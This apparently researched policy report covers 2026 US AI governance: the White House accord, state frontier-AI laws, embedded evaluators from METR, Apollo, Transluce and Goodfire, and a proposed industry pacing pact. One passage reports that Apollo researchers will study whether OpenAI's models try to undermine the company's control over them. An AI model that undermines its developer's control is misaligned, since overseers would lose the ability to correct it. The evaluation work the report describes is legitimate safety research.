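Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. Meta took the lead even though it had refused to sign the EU Code and had funded a campaign against state AI laws. The accord has no penalties, so it burdens Meta much less than the Code or those laws would.

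The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They committed less firmly on the board committee, saying they "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

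The accord goes further than Illinois law in two ways. Companies are due to have auditors a year before the Illinois audit requirement starts, and those auditors have to assess whether a company's controls work, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company kept its promises. But Illinois requires companies to publish a summary of the audit report, while Zuckerberg said the accord's auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Under the accord, companies also decide what the controls and minimum standards are, which is Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution's main criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026).

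Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that left would break no law, though after the June export controls it might hesitate if it thought leaving would annoy the president. As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had passed, so there was no record of compliance. As Mascellino notes, the accord includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

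### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to a more ambitious arrangement than the accord's audits. A team of outside evaluators would have ongoing access similar to that of employees. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

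Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, less than two weeks after Amodei. This is the clearest case in the record of one developer's action influencing a named rival, because Altman responded to a specific pledge by making the same one. The influence of one developer on another is harder to isolate in the 2023 frameworks, since METR and the British government could plausibly have influenced all the developers.

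In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team the promised access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR published the first results on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. SB 53 leaves a developer's reading of its own threshold unchecked, but in this case an outside group with inside information publicly disputed that reading.

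In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers could at least tell how much they had to take on trust.

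OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with rules on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are allowed to explain the limits of their work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's internal tests of its models' alignment.

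These investigations are useful, but they don't give the assessors the continuing access an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this much voluntarily, and he approved of the assessors. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, which is an easier promise to keep. An agreement that the whole industry can sign may raise the standard for companies doing the least and lower it for those that had promised more.

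Either company could also end the arrangement. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, that METR has too few staff, and that it has social ties to the people it assesses, which METR acknowledges. METR's November reviews have since shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public, but they don't resolve the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report.

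### A pact between the companies

In 2026 the sponsors of the three state laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, called on the leading developers to negotiate a pact among themselves, the "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, and third parties would verify the slowdown. The announcement from Senator Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, also cites GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

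The proposal addresses Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause commitment, that stopping alone would put a developer at too great a disadvantage. None of the four regimes limits the speed of development. Under joint limits, each member would lose less by being cautious, and verification would reduce the fear that others were cheating. But the announcement names no company that had accepted the idea and no penalty for leaving. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also need protection from competition law.

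The lawmakers stressed that a pact would not replace state, federal or international action, but they wanted companies to act at once while governments caught up. In saying so, the people who wrote the laws admitted that legislation moves slowly. Newsom signed SB 53 two years after Anthropic's first framework.

### Whether imitation and law are one route

Imitation and law can be seen as stages of one process rather than as competing explanations. Frameworks became law only after several companies had adopted them, and lawmakers relied on that fact. Wiener defended both of his bills as codifying promises companies had already made, and California's legislature called frameworks an industry best practice. Without that earlier imitation, the laws would have been harder to write and much harder to pass.

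Embedded evaluators may be partway through the same shift from company practice to law. Anthropic's pledge in September led OpenAI to make one, and by early December there was a draft bill in Congress to place government evaluators inside AI companies.

But the stages do not always come in that order. Incident reporting became law with little voluntary practice behind it. Illinois passed a law requiring audits in July 2026, when only Anthropic had promised anything close. Six companies agreed to hire auditors two months later, though that summer's hacking incidents explain their agreement better than the Illinois law does. Most companies with frameworks had adopted some version of the pause commitment, but it never became law in any state.

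When a practice went through both stages, law made it harder to abandon. Companies covered by SB 53 can no longer withdraw their frameworks, while the pause commitment, which was only in Anthropic's voluntary policy, lasted less than two months after the law took effect. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that companies keep the practices the law requires and reconsider the others.

The laws have their own weak points. A developer cannot opt out of SB 53, but it can rewrite most of the rules the law makes it follow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the California and New York laws have clauses that keep the rest in force if a court strikes down one part. Those clauses would not help if Congress overrode both laws entirely.

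Law is still the main way to bind a rival that would rather not follow a practice. A company can refuse to join the accord, end an evaluator's access or ignore the lawmakers' letter, and only its reputation will suffer. Executive pressure is the exception because it can stop a release, but it does not rest on a public standard. Imitation has been faster than law at getting practices started, and sometimes more ambitious, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. When a practice becomes law, it is usually a weaker version of what the most careful company does.

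### Who stays outside

Smaller developers are exempt from most of the state duties. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the laws' computing threshold by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. As the number rises, more of these models may come from companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which the laws do not require to have a framework. Large companies can also stay out of voluntary arrangements, as Microsoft and Amazon did with the accord.

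Chinese developers are the larger gap. Crowell, a law firm, reads all three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, but much depends on the thresholds for revenue and computing power. DeepSeek may earn too little to have the full duties. Alibaba's group revenue is far above $500 million, and SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so Alibaba would have the full duties under that law if it has trained a model with enough computing power. Even then, California might struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in the United States.

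The EU has more leverage because it can restrict a model on its market, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot are not on the European Commission's list of signatories, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord. This weakens the promise that law will free American developers from pressure to cut corners, because they can still point to rivals that the law does not effectively bind. Zhipu did sign the Seoul commitments, but two years later it had still not published the framework it promised.
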